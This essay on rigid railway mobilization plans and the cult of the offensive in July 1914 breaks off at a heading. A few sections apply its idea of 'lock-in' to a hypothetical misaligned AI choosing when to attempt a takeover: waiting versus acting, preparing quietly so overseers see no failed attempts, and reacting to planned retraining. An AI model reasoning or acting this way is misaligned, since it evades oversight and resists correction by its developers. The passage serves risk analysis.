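# Rigid war plans and the cult of the offensive in 1914, and whether AI systems could lock themselves in the same way

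## The July crisis and the claim that plans made the war

The July crisis was the five weeks between 28 June 1914, when a Bosnian Serb killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, and 4 August, when Britain declared war on Germany. It began as a quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia and ended with every European great power except Italy at war. In his lecture notes *The Origins of the First World War, Part I*, Van Evera cites an estimate that the war killed about 26 million people, half of them civilians.

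Part of the long argument about the causes of the First World War concerns the armies' plans. Each continental general staff had worked out in advance how to call up its reservists, put them on trains and send them to a frontier. Some writers hold that once these plans were under way, governments could no longer decide whether to go to war. A similar worry applies, at least in principle, to an AI system that makes and carries out long plans, since it might keep following a plan it would no longer choose.

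### Who decided

Few people took part in the decisions of 1914. Herwig (2011), in *Military Doomsday Machine*, counts five to ten in most capitals and perhaps a dozen in London.

| Capital | Head of state or government | Others who counted |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna | Emperor Franz Joseph | Foreign Minister Leopold von Berchtold and the joint council of ministers; Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, chief of the general staff, as adviser |
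| Berlin | Kaiser Wilhelm II | Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg; War Minister Erich von Falkenhayn; Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the general staff |
| St Petersburg | Tsar Nicholas II | Foreign Minister Sergei Sazonov; War Minister Sukhomlinov; Ianushkevich, chief of the general staff; Agriculture Minister Krivoshein |
| Paris | President Raymond Poincaré | Premier René Viviani, to a lesser extent |
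| London | Prime Minister Herbert Asquith | The cabinet, where Foreign Secretary Sir Edward Grey led the minority for war |

Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy formed the Triple Alliance, and France, Russia and Britain formed the looser Entente. In Herwig's reading, none of the treaties obliged anyone to go to war in 1914, and only the Franco-Russian treaty was unambiguous, committing each partner to mobilize if a member of the Triple Alliance did.

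### From Sarajevo to Belgium

Gavrilo Princip, aged nineteen, shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand and his wife in Sarajevo. In *July Crisis 1914*, on 1914-1918-online, Annika Mombauer traces the plot to Belgrade, where the conspirators got weapons and training through the Black Hand, a secret society of Serbian officers. The head of Serbian military intelligence belonged to it, though the Serbian government had not approved the killing. The day after the assassination, Conrad demanded mobilization against Serbia, but Berchtold first wanted to know what Germany would do.

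On 5 July an Austrian envoy, Count Hoyos, reached Berlin, and Wilhelm promised Germany's full support even if war with Russia followed. This promise is now known as the "blank cheque". German leaders expected rearmament and new railways to make Russia unbeatable within a few years (Herwig puts the completion of the Russian programme at about 1917). Bethmann thought Germany stood to gain either way, because Russia would either fight before it was ready or back down, which might break up the Entente.

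On 7 July ministers in Vienna agreed to provoke a war by sending Serbia an ultimatum that it would almost certainly refuse. Only the Hungarian premier, István Tisza, objected. The ministers then waited more than two weeks, partly because soldiers were away on harvest leave and partly because Poincaré was due in St Petersburg, where he and the Tsar could have agreed on a response. The ultimatum reached Belgrade on the evening of 23 July, as Poincaré was starting home by sea, and gave Serbia forty-eight hours to reply. Serbia accepted nearly all of it but would not let Austrian officials join the murder inquiry. Austria-Hungary broke off relations and ordered mobilization against Serbia that same evening. It declared war on 28 July and shelled Belgrade the next day, although its army would not be ready to attack until 12 August. According to Van Evera, Germany suggested the early declaration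 to prevent British mediation. Up to this point, the ministers in Vienna had chosen their timing deliberately, and railway timetables had not forced their decisions.

From 24 July the military steps followed quickly, and their order matters to later arguments. Van Evera gives the Russian steps as follows. On 24 July the ministers agreed in principle to mobilize against Austria-Hungary, but not Germany, if Austria attacked Serbia. At four in the afternoon on 25 July, two hours before Serbia's deadline, Russia ordered preliminary measures against both powers, which the Germans noticed within a day or two. France also began preliminary measures on 25 July. On 29 July Russia ordered partial mobilization, which covered only some military districts. At four in the afternoon on 30 July it ordered general mobilization, which covered all of them, after officers had warned that a partial mobilization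 would hamper a full one later.

German leaders meanwhile gave Vienna conflicting advice. Wilhelm read the Serbian reply late, on 28 July, and concluded that "every cause of war falls to the ground". He wanted Austria to offer a "Halt in Belgrade", in which its army would stop at the Serbian capital while the powers negotiated. Bethmann passed this on half a day later and in weak terms. He did not press Vienna in earnest until 2:55 a.m. on 30 July, after a warning that Britain would fight. About ten hours later, at 1 p.m., Moltke walked into a meeting and got the effort stopped, pointing to the Russian and French preparations. An hour after that he telegraphed Vienna to urge mobilization against Russia. News of Russia's general mobilization had not yet reached him.

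According to a wartime British chronology reproduced in *On This Day*, Germany announced a state of imminent danger of war on 31 July and told Russia that it would mobilize unless all Russian military measures stopped within twelve hours. The formal threat arrived only at midnight. Wilhelm signed the mobilization order on 1 August, and Germany declared war on Russia the same day. The order, reproduced by GHDI, an online archive of German historical documents, set 2 August as the first day of mobilization.

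On 2 August, as German troops entered Luxembourg, Germany asked Belgium for passage through its territory. To justify this, Germany claimed in its note, reproduced in *German Request for and Belgian Denial of Free Passage through Belgium* (2015), to have reliable information of a French march towards the Meuse. But the French government had pulled its troops back ten kilometres from the border to prevent an accident from starting the fighting. Belgium refused on 3 August. Germany declared war on France that day and invaded Belgium the next, and Britain, whose cabinet had been split until then, entered the war.

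### Mobilization, deployment and the war plan

In peacetime, a European army was only the core of the force it would field in war. *Mobilization* means calling up reservists and equipping the army to its wartime strength. It multiplied the size of the French and Russian armies by about two and a half and the German and Austrian ones by 2.8, according to figures Van Evera takes from the historian Niall Ferguson. *Deployment* means then moving the mobilized army, mostly by rail, to its starting positions near a frontier. A *war plan* covered both steps and the campaign that followed. It set out which enemy to fight first, where each part of the army would go, and what it would do on arrival.

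General staffs, the bodies of officers who wrote these plans, had spread across Europe in imitation of Prussia. Seligmann's *Pre-war Military Planning* (2019) attributes this to Prussia's victories in the wars that unified Germany. Railways were central to the last of these wars, against France in 1870. According to Derrick's *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914*, the Prussians got 462,000 men to the French frontier to face 270,000. Their commander was the elder Helmuth von Moltke, uncle of the Moltke in the table above. In 1870 a double-track line could carry twelve trains a day. By 1914 it could carry sixty, and armies had grown to match, so nobody could arrange movements on that scale after a crisis had begun.

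An army that has deployed can in principle stand still. Russia's leaders insisted in July that their mobilization did not make war unavoidable, and this had some merit, because their forces needed weeks to gather for an attack. Germany had no such interval. In the traditional account, which Seligmann sets out, its general staff expected to face France and Russia together and planned to beat them one after the other. Russia could retreat almost without limit, so France had to come first. Fortresses and hills protected the Franco-German border, so the attack had to go through Belgium. After a quick victory, trains would carry the army east. Historians have since questioned parts of that account, especially the belief in a short war, but Germany did attack through Belgium.

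Such a plan could work only if it started at once. Every day that Russia spent mobilizing reduced the time Germany had to beat France, and any lead Germany gained by mobilizing quickly would fade if its army waited. The plan therefore opened with a surprise attack on Belgium directly after mobilization began, with the first border crossings due within hours, according to Mental Floss' *France Mobilizes, Germany Declares War on Russia*. An order to mobilize in Berlin was in practice an order to invade. A Russian minister who thought of mobilization as a stern warning short of war could easily miss this, and Van Evera believes that Sazonov and the Tsar did miss it until late in the crisis.

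### War by timetable

The British historian A. J. P. Taylor made the best-known case against the plans. In a short illustrated history published in 1963, he wrote that the war was "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables". His reasoning, as Derrick quotes it, began with the size of the conscript armies. Millions of men could move only by rail, nobody could improvise a railway movement, and once it had begun the carriages "must roll remorselessly and inevitably to their predestined goal". A government that stopped halfway would have thrown its own army into confusion and perhaps lost its one opportunity. In his 1969 book *War by Time-Table*, Taylor extended the argument to deterrence. The powers had built their armies partly to frighten one another out of war, and the deterrent, he wrote, "failed to deter". He added that there was a contemporary moral for those who like to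 find one, and readers living under the threat of nuclear war can hardly have missed it.

Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, gave the claim its other famous label, the "doomsday machine". The term is nuclear jargon from the 1950s and 1960s for a weapon that goes off automatically when triggered. In a 1976 speech, Kissinger spoke of nations that "slid into a war whose causes they did not understand", and in his book *Diplomacy* (1994) he described a doomsday machine with a political half and a military half. His version relies less on trains than Taylor's does. He traced the problem to the 1890s, when France and Russia negotiated their military alliance and came to treat mobilization, rather than the first shot, as the act that started a war. If each ally must mobilize when an enemy does, a local dispute can become a general war without anyone deciding that it should.

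Herwig calls the timetable argument specious because the generals' pleas for mobilization had no effect until the politicians had decided on war. *New Light on 1914* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017) reports that Trachtenberg further doubts that the armies cut short a healthy diplomacy. He argues that the governments had given little thought to the terms of a settlement, and that the danger of war was the main thing that could have made them bargain.

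### Three kinds of lock-in

The claim that plans made the war combines several complaints that all involve *lock-in*, a state in which a decision-maker keeps to a course it would not choose afresh because it has no time to change, would lose too much by changing, or never considers changing. A general who wanted war all along, and finds that the plan brings it about, is therefore not locked in. Van Evera offers two readings of Moltke's conduct on 30 July: either he had hoped for peace and now felt forced to keep pace with Russia, or he had wanted a preventive war for some time and feared that Bethmann would waste the pretext. Moltke was locked in only on the first reading.

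*Technical rigidity* is lock-in that occurs because a plan's parts depend on one another and cannot be rearranged in the time available. Suppose a couple decide, three hours before their noon wedding, to move it to four o'clock. The registrar has another ceremony at four, the cooks have started, and half the guests have a train at six. The couple could have solved all these small problems with a month's notice, but not that morning. Taylor's argument about trains concerns this kind of lock-in.

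*Strategic pressure* is lock-in that arises because a rival is expected to gain from any pause or change. A house buyer might want another week to have the roof surveyed, and nothing in her own arrangements prevents it, but she signs today because a second buyer is ready to sign tomorrow. The French commander, Joseph Joffre, reasoned the same way on 31 July, when he warned his government that each day's delay in mobilizing would mean losing fifteen to twenty kilometres of French territory.

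*Organizational rigidity* arises when the people who decide do not know the plan, or the people who know it will not offer another. Suppose a plumber tells a householder that the new boiler can only go in the kitchen. It could also go in the hall with two more days of pipework, but the householder doesn't know enough to ask. Bethmann was in a worse position because, according to Van Evera, the chancellor did not learn until 31 July that his own army's plan opened with an attack on the Belgian fortress city of Liège.

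The technical, organizational and strategic problems are easy to confuse because one episode can involve more than one of them. When Russia's ministers agreed to a partial mobilization on 24 July, the chief of staff failed to tell them that the army had no workable way to carry it out. If Van Evera is right, the missing plan was a technical problem and the chief of staff's silence was an organizational one. The distinction matters because each problem needs a different remedy. A second set of timetables, drawn up in peacetime, would reduce technical rigidity but would not help a government that fears its neighbour. A credible promise that the neighbour will also wait would ease strategic pressure, but it would not help a chancellor who hasn't seen the plan.

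### The same question about an AI system

The three definitions require only a planner, a plan with many steps, and a world that changes while the plan is under way. The planner could be an army, a person, or a *misaligned AI*, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. The worst case that AI safety researchers consider is a *takeover attempt*, in which such a system tries to gain a degree of control that people could not take back.

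An AI model needs a *scaffold* to keep a long plan going. The scaffold is the software that stores the model's plan and memory, gives it tools and runs it step by step. Many copies of one model can run at once. Each running copy is an *instance* with its own context and task, so an instance that is searching a database may have no record of what another has just agreed to in an email.

Suppose a misaligned system is deciding whether to make an attempt now or later. If it waits, its developers may retrain it, replace it or discover its goals, but it may also gain wider access and better odds of success. The better choice depends partly on whether the system can change its plans. If it can, it loses little by preparing quietly, dropping whatever stops working and holding off until its chances are good. People might then see no failed attempts that could warn them.

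The outcome is harder to predict if the plan is rigid. The system might continue with its plan even after a routine update fixed a security flaw it relied on, which would give people a fair chance of catching it. It might also recognize its own rigidity and wait to start until it was nearly certain of success. Or its preparations, like German mobilization, might have no safe stopping point, so that news of a planned retraining triggered an attempt it would otherwise have delayed for a year.

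Each kind of lock-in has a possible counterpart in AI systems. The steps of the attempt might depend on one another too tightly to rearrange. The system might expect its developers, or a rival AI, to use any pause against it. A scaffold might keep giving an old plan to instances that have no way to detect that it is out of date. But the German general staff had not shown the chancellor all of its 1914 plan, whereas a single AI system might hold its whole plan at once and rewrite any part of it in minutes.

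## Why a railway mobilization was hard to change or stop

A mobilization was technically rigid to the extent that its steps had to wait for other steps, and in 1914 a great many did. According to Rauchensteiner's *The First World War* (2014), Austria-Hungary alone had to move about one and a half million men, a million horses and 200,000 tonnes of supplies. Its officers had fixed the order of movement long before. Russia and Austria-Hungary both tried to change course in the last week of July. Staff officers in both countries called the change impossible, but in each case it later looked at least partly possible.

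### From the call-up notice to the frontier

A reservist lived as a civilian but stayed on the army's register. When his government ordered mobilization, telegrams went out to the military districts, local officials put up notices, and he travelled to a depot to collect a uniform and a rifle. Meanwhile, the army took horses from farms and businesses because it needed them to pull its guns and wagons. A battalion could leave only when it had its men, weapons and animals, so its departure date depended on whichever arrived last. Regular soldiers also had to receive the reservists, so a regiment away on summer manoeuvres had to come home first.

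Russia needed longer to mobilize than its neighbours. jwsleser (2011), a contributor to the Great War Forum who cites the historian Bruce Menning, writes that in 1909 Russia's three western districts had to bring sixteen corps up to strength, while the rest of the empire had only fifteen. Many reservists therefore had to travel a long way before their units could leave. A forum post is weak evidence for exact figures. The arrangement matters to the dispute over partial mobilization because a corps in one district could depend on men from another.

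The railways had to switch from civilian to military traffic as the army mobilized. Guards went to the bridges and companies emptied civilian freight out of boxcars, according to the magazine site HistoryNet. Austria-Hungary kept very few spare locomotives and carriages, so the army had to take them from ordinary traffic. Planners had to calculate each date precisely because civilian services would shrink or stop from then on. The Orient Express stopped running on 27 July. One train from Salzburg to Vienna ran in eleven sections to get holidaymakers home, Rauchensteiner reports. In Britain, the scheme for sending troops to France came from a small, isolated War Office directorate that Henry Wilson took over in August 1910. *Henry Wilson and the role of civil-military cooperation* (Phillips, 2025) examines how far that planning relied on civilians.

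A military timetable gave each unit a line, a train and a departure time. An Austro-Hungarian troop train had at most fifty carriages, enough for an infantry battalion or a squadron of cavalry. Every train on every line went at about the pace of the weakest locomotive, some 18 kilometres an hour, which Rauchensteiner compares to the speed of a bicycle. German trains averaged 30. The uniform pace kept trains from catching up with one another. On a line with sixty trains a day, they ran twenty-four minutes and only about seven kilometres apart, so a train that broke down for two hours would have held up the next five. In return, the army accepted slow journeys. The headquarters of the Fourth Army took forty hours to get from Vienna to the area of Przemyśl, three times as long as in peacetime.

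The unloading stations were another limit. Before the war Conrad had moved the unloading zone in Galicia, the empire's north-eastern province, back from the Russian frontier to the rivers San and Dniester. The railway office expected no difficulty because the trains would have a shorter journey. But some of the new stations had platforms too short for fifty carriages, so crews had to shunt the trains back and forth. The troops also had further to walk. According to Rauchensteiner, the Third Army spent seven days on trains and about as long marching on bad roads, and assembled only on 26 August.

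The early steps took time but committed the army to very little. Austria-Hungary ordered mobilization against Serbia on Saturday 25 July. The regulations required an alarm period of at least twenty-four hours for closing the frontiers, and the weekend added to the delay, so the first official day of mobilization was Tuesday 28 July. The men had that day free to settle their private affairs. Thirty-one trains left for the Balkans on 30 July and forty-two more on 31 July.

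### The railway race

More track allowed more trains a day, which shortened a deployment. Rauchensteiner calculates that by 1914 Russia's lines to its deployment zones could carry 260 trains a day, and Austria-Hungary's lines to Galicia could carry 153. At those rates, a hypothetical deployment of 3,000 trains would take Russia about twelve days and Austria-Hungary about twenty. Austria-Hungary's four other lines, to the Serbian border, could carry a total of 112 trains a day.

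Stevenson (1999), in *War by timetable*, treats the building of these lines before 1914 as a railway race. In the west the race went back decades. Mitchell (1992), in *The Great Train Race*, describes the confusion at French stations when war broke out in 1870 and the plan that the minister Charles de Freycinet drew up at the end of that decade. The plan included nearly 8,000 kilometres of line that would double as military connections. France built an average of 1,128 kilometres of track a year in the early 1880s but 322 a year between 1893 and 1906. Prussia bought nearly all the lines north of the Main and ran them itself. Its railway association set common technical standards across Germany, Austria-Hungary and the Netherlands, which made it easier to send one state's carriages over another's track.

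In the east the change came later and faster. *Pre-war Military Planning (Russian Empire)* (Sergeev, 2014) gives several estimates of how long Russia needed to mobilize. German intelligence put it at thirty days in 1906, and the Russian general staff put it at sixteen to eighteen days in 1911 and thirteen to fifteen in 1913. New track cannot account for the whole drop, because the figures come from different staffs and the Germans were guessing at a rival's timetable just after Russia had lost a war to Japan. Still, by 1914 Russia had seven main lines to its western borders. Its staff estimated that Germany would be ready against Russia within twelve days and Austria-Hungary within sixteen. In late July, a Bavarian diplomat in Vienna reported a similar figure for Austria-Hungary, fourteen to sixteen days, in a dispatch printed in *Bayerische Dokumente zum Kriegsausbruch und zum Versailler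 Schuldspruch* (Dirr, 1925).

Troops from the Caucasus and Turkestan took much longer to arrive than Russia's average suggests. They needed forty days to reach the front, and that time had been growing. Russia's plan, adopted in 1912, dealt with this by starting the attack before general mobilization was complete. France had wanted a quick Russian attack since the 1890s, when the two allies agreed that France would field 1.3 million men and Russia 700,000 to 800,000.

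A faster timetable also left less room for changes. Austria-Hungary planned to use all its lines for the deployment, so redirecting an army would have meant fitting its trains among those already running. Each gain in speed also gave the neighbouring staffs another reason to fear a day's delay.

### Russia from 24 to 30 July

The partial mobilization that Russia's ministers agreed to in principle on 24 July covered four military districts, Kiev, Odessa, Moscow and Kazan, but left out Warsaw, which faced both Germany and Austria-Hungary. General Sergei Dobrorolsky, who ran the general staff's mobilization section, later wrote the best-known inside account of the days that followed, but it needs to be read with care. Tarasov (2023), in *Мобилизация как провокация* ("Mobilization as provocation"), finds that Dobrorolsky liked to present himself as the one soldier who had known from the start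 that war with Germany was coming. Frantz, in *Die russische Mobilmachung 1914*, welcomed the memoir when it appeared but doubted that historians would ever get an objective picture of that week in St Petersburg.

On 25 and 26 July Russia entered the "period preparatory to war", under rules the Tsar had approved in March 1913. According to Sergeev, the rules required the ministers of war, the navy and foreign affairs to agree that war was inevitable, and then the cabinet and the Tsar to endorse their view. The ministers of 1914 nevertheless treated the step as a precaution. The historians Anthony Heywood and Bruce Menning, whose work Tarasov summarizes, found that the measures begun on 24 and 25 July stopped short of mobilization. No units received orders to move towards the frontier, and none travelled there by rail.

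Foreign diplomats could not easily tell the difference. In a telegram included in Dirr's collection, the Bavarian envoy reported early on 26 July that the Russian army had cancelled all manoeuvres and recalled its troops to their garrisons, and that mobilization was under way in Kiev and apparently in Moscow and Warsaw. The news about Kiev was at least three days early, but a regiment returning from manoeuvres looks the same whether or not its reservists are about to join it.

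On 29 July the Tsar signed two orders, one for partial and one for general mobilization. The general order also needed ministers' signatures, which Dobrorolsky collected. He found the interior minister, Maklakov, praying in his office. The navy minister, Grigorovich, could hardly believe the news and told him that the fleet was in no state to fight Germany. That evening Dobrorolsky was at the central telegraph office, ready to send the general order, when the Tsar cancelled it. Nicholas had received a telegram from Wilhelm and would allow only partial mobilization. That order went out during the night.

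The next day Sazonov and the army's leaders pressed the Tsar again. He gave way in the afternoon, and new telegrams made 31 July the first day of general mobilization.

### How far partial mobilization was really impossible

The generals based their case partly on the war plan. Russia's Schedule 19 had two variants, A for a war in which Germany attacked France first and G for one in which Germany attacked Russia instead. According to Sergeev, both variants put armies on both frontiers and differed mainly in whether the Fourth Army would face Austria-Hungary or Germany. Neither covered a war against Austria-Hungary alone. The American historian Sean McMeekin argues that a partial mobilization was never workable, because it could not use Warsaw's railway junction. In his view, it was a diplomatic trick to show France, and above all Britain, that Russia had given Germany no pretext for war.

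Tarasov notes that Dobrorolsky himself came to a milder conclusion in a later version of his memoirs, where he wrote that the army could have mobilized the four districts without delay. But if a general mobilization had then been needed, carriages would already have been running towards the Austro-Hungarian frontier when the general timetable required them elsewhere, and some reservists would have been in the wrong place. Russian officials gave the French ambassador the same explanation late on 29 July. They told him that if Russia mobilized thirteen corps against Austria-Hungary that day and Germany joined in the next, nothing would protect Poland or the border with East Prussia.

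The danger of partial mobilization depended on whether Germany would fight. The officers assumed that it would, since Germany and Austria-Hungary were close allies. That was a sensible forecast, but it was a political one, and railway experts had no special authority to make it. A minister who heard only that partial mobilization was technically impossible could not have known that he was free to disagree.

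The staff could also have prepared an alternative. McMeekin himself reports that Vladimir Kokovtsov, the premier at the time, raised the same objection in November 1912, twenty months before the crisis. Yet the mobilization schedule Russia adopted in 1913 kept the main features of the old one. By July 1914 it was too late to write a separate plan against Austria-Hungary, so the technical problem was real, but it resulted from a choice made in peacetime.

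Russia ordered a partial mobilization and followed it with a general one within about a day, and the catastrophe the generals feared did not happen. By about 20 August Russian armies were fighting inside East Prussia. This is only weak evidence against the generals' fears, because the second order came before many troop trains were running. A gap of a week might have done far more damage.

Some historians go further and treat the decision of 24 and 25 July as the point of no return, quoting Dobrorolsky in support. McMeekin quotes him as calling the war "already a settled matter", and Christopher Clark as calling it "already a decided thing". Tarasov objects that English-speaking scholars mostly rely on the French and German translations. The Russian phrase is impersonal and fatalistic, closer to saying that war was now bound to come, and in context it could even mean that Germany had settled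 the question. Clark himself thinks the decision narrowed the choices without removing them.

### Austria-Hungary's Second Army

Austria-Hungary had allowed for a change of plan by dividing its army into three groups, one of which could go to either front. Norman Stone's *Moltke-Conrad* (1966) gives the strength of each group in July 1914.

| Group | Infantry divisions | Destination |
|---|---|---|
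| A group (First, Third and Fourth Armies) | 28½ | Galicia, against Russia |
| B group (Second Army) | 12 | Serbia, or Galicia if Russia entered the war |
| Minimal Balkan group (Fifth and Sixth Armies) | 8 | Serbia |

Conrad told the emperor in April 1914 that the B group should turn north before the fifth day of a mobilization against Serbia, and at the latest before the sixteenth. The staff had outlined the rail movements and calculated the times. Rauchensteiner writes that the railway office doubted the switch would work in practice, but Conrad took no notice. He repeatedly said that he had to know by the fifth day whether Russia would fight. The first day was 28 July, so the fifth was 1 August.

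The news of Russia's mobilization came in time, and on 31 July Austria-Hungary ordered its own general mobilization. That day Conrad asked Colonel Johann Straub, the head of the railway office, what would happen if he broke off the Balkan deployment and sent everything against Russia. Straub wrote in his log that it would be a catastrophe and that the railways could not do it. He argued that a sudden change would split formations, sending one regiment of a brigade to Serbia and the other towards Galicia. He also thought the change unnecessary, because the troops could go to the Balkans first and still reach Galicia on time. On 1 August he added that he could not take responsibility for a reversal under any circumstances.

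The record does not support Straub very well. Only 73 trains had left for the Balkans on 30 and 31 July. Rauchensteiner equates them with about four divisions, while Stone, working from Straub's own log, thinks they carried mostly headquarters troops, perhaps 15,000 men in all. On either count, most of the B group had not yet left. The lines to Galicia were also free. General Béla von Lengyel pointed out in 1964 that the A group would not begin its rail journey until between 7 and 11 August, so the B group, which was four days ahead of it, could have used the empty track. Stone adopts this argument and finds it unanswerable. Rauchensteiner agrees that the staff could have halted and redirected the trains, but concedes that nobody could have sent whole units back to barracks after crowds had seen them off with flags, flowers and brass bands.

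Straub's difficulty was real. His office had been amending the same basic railway plan since 1908 without ever rewriting it, and had just had to add the new unloading zone in Galicia. Even if the track had been empty, somebody would have had to write new orders for a whole army in a few days. But Stone suspects that some staff officers also arranged the technical details to suit their wish for the B group to destroy Serbia. His evidence is at best suggestive. The log for 29 July records that Straub and two colleagues discussed the Russian mobilization and found that they held the same views, but not what those views were.

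Conrad, too, had wanted to destroy Serbia for years, and he knew that the emperor wanted Serbia beaten first. Rauchensteiner reports that on 31 July Conrad gave the Balkan trains priority wherever they met trains bound for Galicia, even as Wilhelm, Moltke, Bethmann and Tisza all urged him to put Russia first. He still hoped to beat Serbia quickly and then turn north. Straub's answer therefore hardly locked him in that day, because it suited a course he would probably have chosen anyway. Franz Joseph admitted in January 1915 that putting Serbia first had been a mistake.

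On 1 August Conrad suddenly changed his mind and wanted to redirect the Second Army and parts of the Fifth and Sixth, but the Balkan deployment went on. He ordered the recall of the Second Army on 5 August. Lengyel believed that Russia's unexpectedly quick mobilization forced him to do so. Stone rejects this, because nobody could have seen how fast the Russians were until about three weeks into the war. Moltke may have had more influence on the decision. Conrad had counted on the Germans to do much of the fighting in the east, and on 2 August Moltke withdrew his promise of a German attack there.

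By now Conrad could not stop the Second Army's move to the Danube. Its staff had been at Petrovaradin since 1 August, and its troops kept arriving. On 6 August General Oskar Potiorek, the commander in the Balkans, learned that he would lose the army. He could use it until it left, provided that it did not cross the river. Its trains for Galicia were to leave between 18 and 21 August, and most of its troops arrived there only at the end of August and in early September. Commanders sent them in piecemeal to support the Third Army, without success, while other urgently needed divisions were still "sitting in trains", as Rauchensteiner puts it. On 11 September Conrad ordered a general retreat. Austria-Hungary had lost about 350,000 men on the Russian front in under a month. The missing divisions were only one cause of the defeat, since Conrad had also misjudged where the main Russian force was.

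### Before and after the first trains

On 29 July the Tsar could cancel a general mobilization in an evening because the order was signed but nobody had sent the telegrams. Franz Joseph had a similar opportunity for most of the five days after 25 July. Cancelling would have been harder for him, since his reservists were already leaving home, but he would have had few trains to recall.

Once the trains were running, changes became harder each day. On the evening of 31 July, Conrad had 73 trains to deal with. As many as 560 more left between 1 August and 5 August, when he recalled the Second Army, if the lines to Serbia ran at full capacity. Stopping these trains would still have been easier than redirecting them, because the staff needed only somewhere to hold each train without blocking the line. Redirecting a train required a free path on another line, food at the new halts, a station with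 long enough platforms, and a place for its regiment in a different army's plan.

With enough time, the same staffs could make much bigger changes. *The Russian Army and the Conduct of Operations in 1914* (Walsh, 2016) compares Russia's 1910 plan with its 1912 successor. The 1910 plan placed four armies on the border with East Prussia and one against Austria-Hungary. In the variant of the 1912 plan that the Russians thought most likely to apply, two armies faced East Prussia and three faced Austria-Hungary, and all five were to attack. The general staff had two years to make that change, but in July 1914 only six days passed between the first talk of a partial mobilization and the order for a general one.

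## How belief in the offensive made waiting look dangerous

In the last week of July, a general staff had too little time to write a new war plan, and governments refused to wait, which left even less. A country that trusted its defences could have let its neighbour finish mobilizing while diplomats kept talking, but hardly any leader in 1914 thought his own country could safely do so. Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War*, attributes their haste to the *cult of the offensive*, the widespread prewar belief that attackers hold the advantage and that wars are short and decisive. His argument concerns strategic pressure more than railways. Even a general who could turn his trains round in an afternoon would be afraid to stop them if he thought a day's pause could lose him a province.

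### What soldiers and civilians believed

Alfred von Schlieffen, the former German chief of staff behind the 1914 plan, held that attack was the best defence. In 1912 Joffre said that the French army "no longer knows any other law than the offensive", and his deputy, General de Castelnau, offered to conquer Europe with 700,000 men. Van Evera finds milder forms of the belief in Britain and Russia, and he finds it even in Belgium, where some officers argued that their small army had to attack to avoid being ignored. Many civilians agreed. Bethmann expected a "brief storm", and the Kaiser told departing troops in August that they would be home before the leaves fell.

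The belief in the offensive also had a political side. Many Germans expected weaker states to join a strong one, which political scientists call bandwagoning, though those states might just as well combine against it. If victims give in and onlookers join the winner, conquest is easy even for an army that fights no better than its enemies. Gottlieb von Jagow, the foreign secretary, thought the German fleet would make Britain hesitate to protect France. On 3 August, the day Belgium refused to let the German army through, Moltke still hoped to reach an understanding with the Belgian government.

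The evidence in fact favoured the defence. Repeating rifles, machine guns and barbed wire helped defenders. Railways did too, because defenders could bring up reserves by train and tear up the track as they retreated, forcing the attackers to walk. In Van Evera's view, four earlier wars had shown the power of the defence: the American Civil War, Russia's war against Turkey in 1877–78, Britain's against the Boers in South Africa, and Japan's against Russia in Manchuria. The political scientist Jack Snyder (1984), in *Civil-Military Relations and the Cult of the Offensive, 1914 and 1984*, points to the fighting in South Africa and Manchuria, where entrenchment and accurate fire had given defenders a huge advantage.

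Some officers answered that attackers would need higher morale, and that attacking would itself raise it. Others accepted that defenders would win the firefight but denied that this decided the campaign. The German writer Friedrich von Bernhardi called defence the stronger form of fighting but thought the offensive far superior in war as a whole. Both could be true in principle, because an army can break through a weakly held sector and then defend what it has taken. But the attackers have to break through first, and the explanations of how they would do so were poor.

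### Foch's calculation

Ferdinand Foch, a French military theorist who later commanded the Allied armies, claimed to show mathematically that better firearms favour the attack. In his example, 2,000 men attack 1,000 and every man fires once a minute, so the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If every man has a rifle that fires ten times a minute, the attackers' surplus rises to 10,000.

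The subtraction is correct, but the surplus comes from having twice as many men, not from attacking. The 2,000 would have the same surplus if they were defending. The ratio of fire also stays at two to one whichever rifle both sides use.

Foch's worst mistake was to treat both sides as equally easy to hit. Attackers have to cross open ground, where they can hardly aim, while defenders shoot from a trench. Suppose the crossing takes five minutes and one in fifty of the defenders' shots hits an attacker. With the slow rifle, the 1,000 defenders fire 5,000 rounds and hit 100 attackers. With the fast one, they fire 50,000 rounds and hit 1,000, half the attacking force. On these figures, the faster rifle, which Foch thought helped the attack, would have wrecked it.

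### Five dangers

Van Evera's theory builds on work by the political scientist Robert Jervis. When attack is easy, a small advantage in numbers lets an army take a lot of territory, so governments have to worry about small advantages. Van Evera derives five dangers from this and finds all of them in 1914.

When states believe in the offensive, their foreign policy becomes more aggressive, because conquest seems easier and they want buffers and allies against neighbours who reason in the same way. Bethmann wondered whether to plant trees on his estate near Berlin, since he expected the Russians to be there in a few years. Allies also stay closer to one another. One French commentator calculated in July that each Serbian soldier who died in the Balkans would free one more Prussian to fight France.

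The reward for moving first also grows, which raises the risk of *preemptive war*, where a state strikes because the enemy is about to strike. Van Evera also counts a mobilization as preemptive if it forestalls the enemy's and sets off a war. In a *preventive war*, a state strikes because it expects its relative power to decline, and this danger also increases when small shifts in strength matter more. German leaders already feared that Russia, which planned to enlarge its peacetime army by 40 per cent over four years, would soon be too strong for them. They could have been less alarmed by the Russian programme if they had trusted their defences.

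Belief in the offensive makes diplomacy riskier. Governments try to present their rivals with a fait accompli, as Austria-Hungary did with its early declaration of war, because the possible gain seems worth the risk. They also keep more secrets, since a leaked plan could lose them the war. German leaders never made it clear to the other powers that a German mobilization meant war, probably in part because they needed to hide the surprise attack on Liège. British ministers therefore spent much of the crisis on plans for keeping the peace after the armies had mobilized, although they needed to stop Russia from mobilizing at all.

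Fear of attack also made the plans harder to change. A muddled mobilization is dangerous only if a neighbour can exploit it, so a staff officer's warning against improvising carried more weight when everyone thought the offensive was strong. Van Evera suspects that the Russian staff did not prepare for partial mobilization because ministers might have ordered it if it had been ready. He has little direct evidence of the officers' reasoning and infers it from their opinions on related subjects. If he is right, fear of Germany led the officers to withhold an option from their government.

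### How much a day was worth

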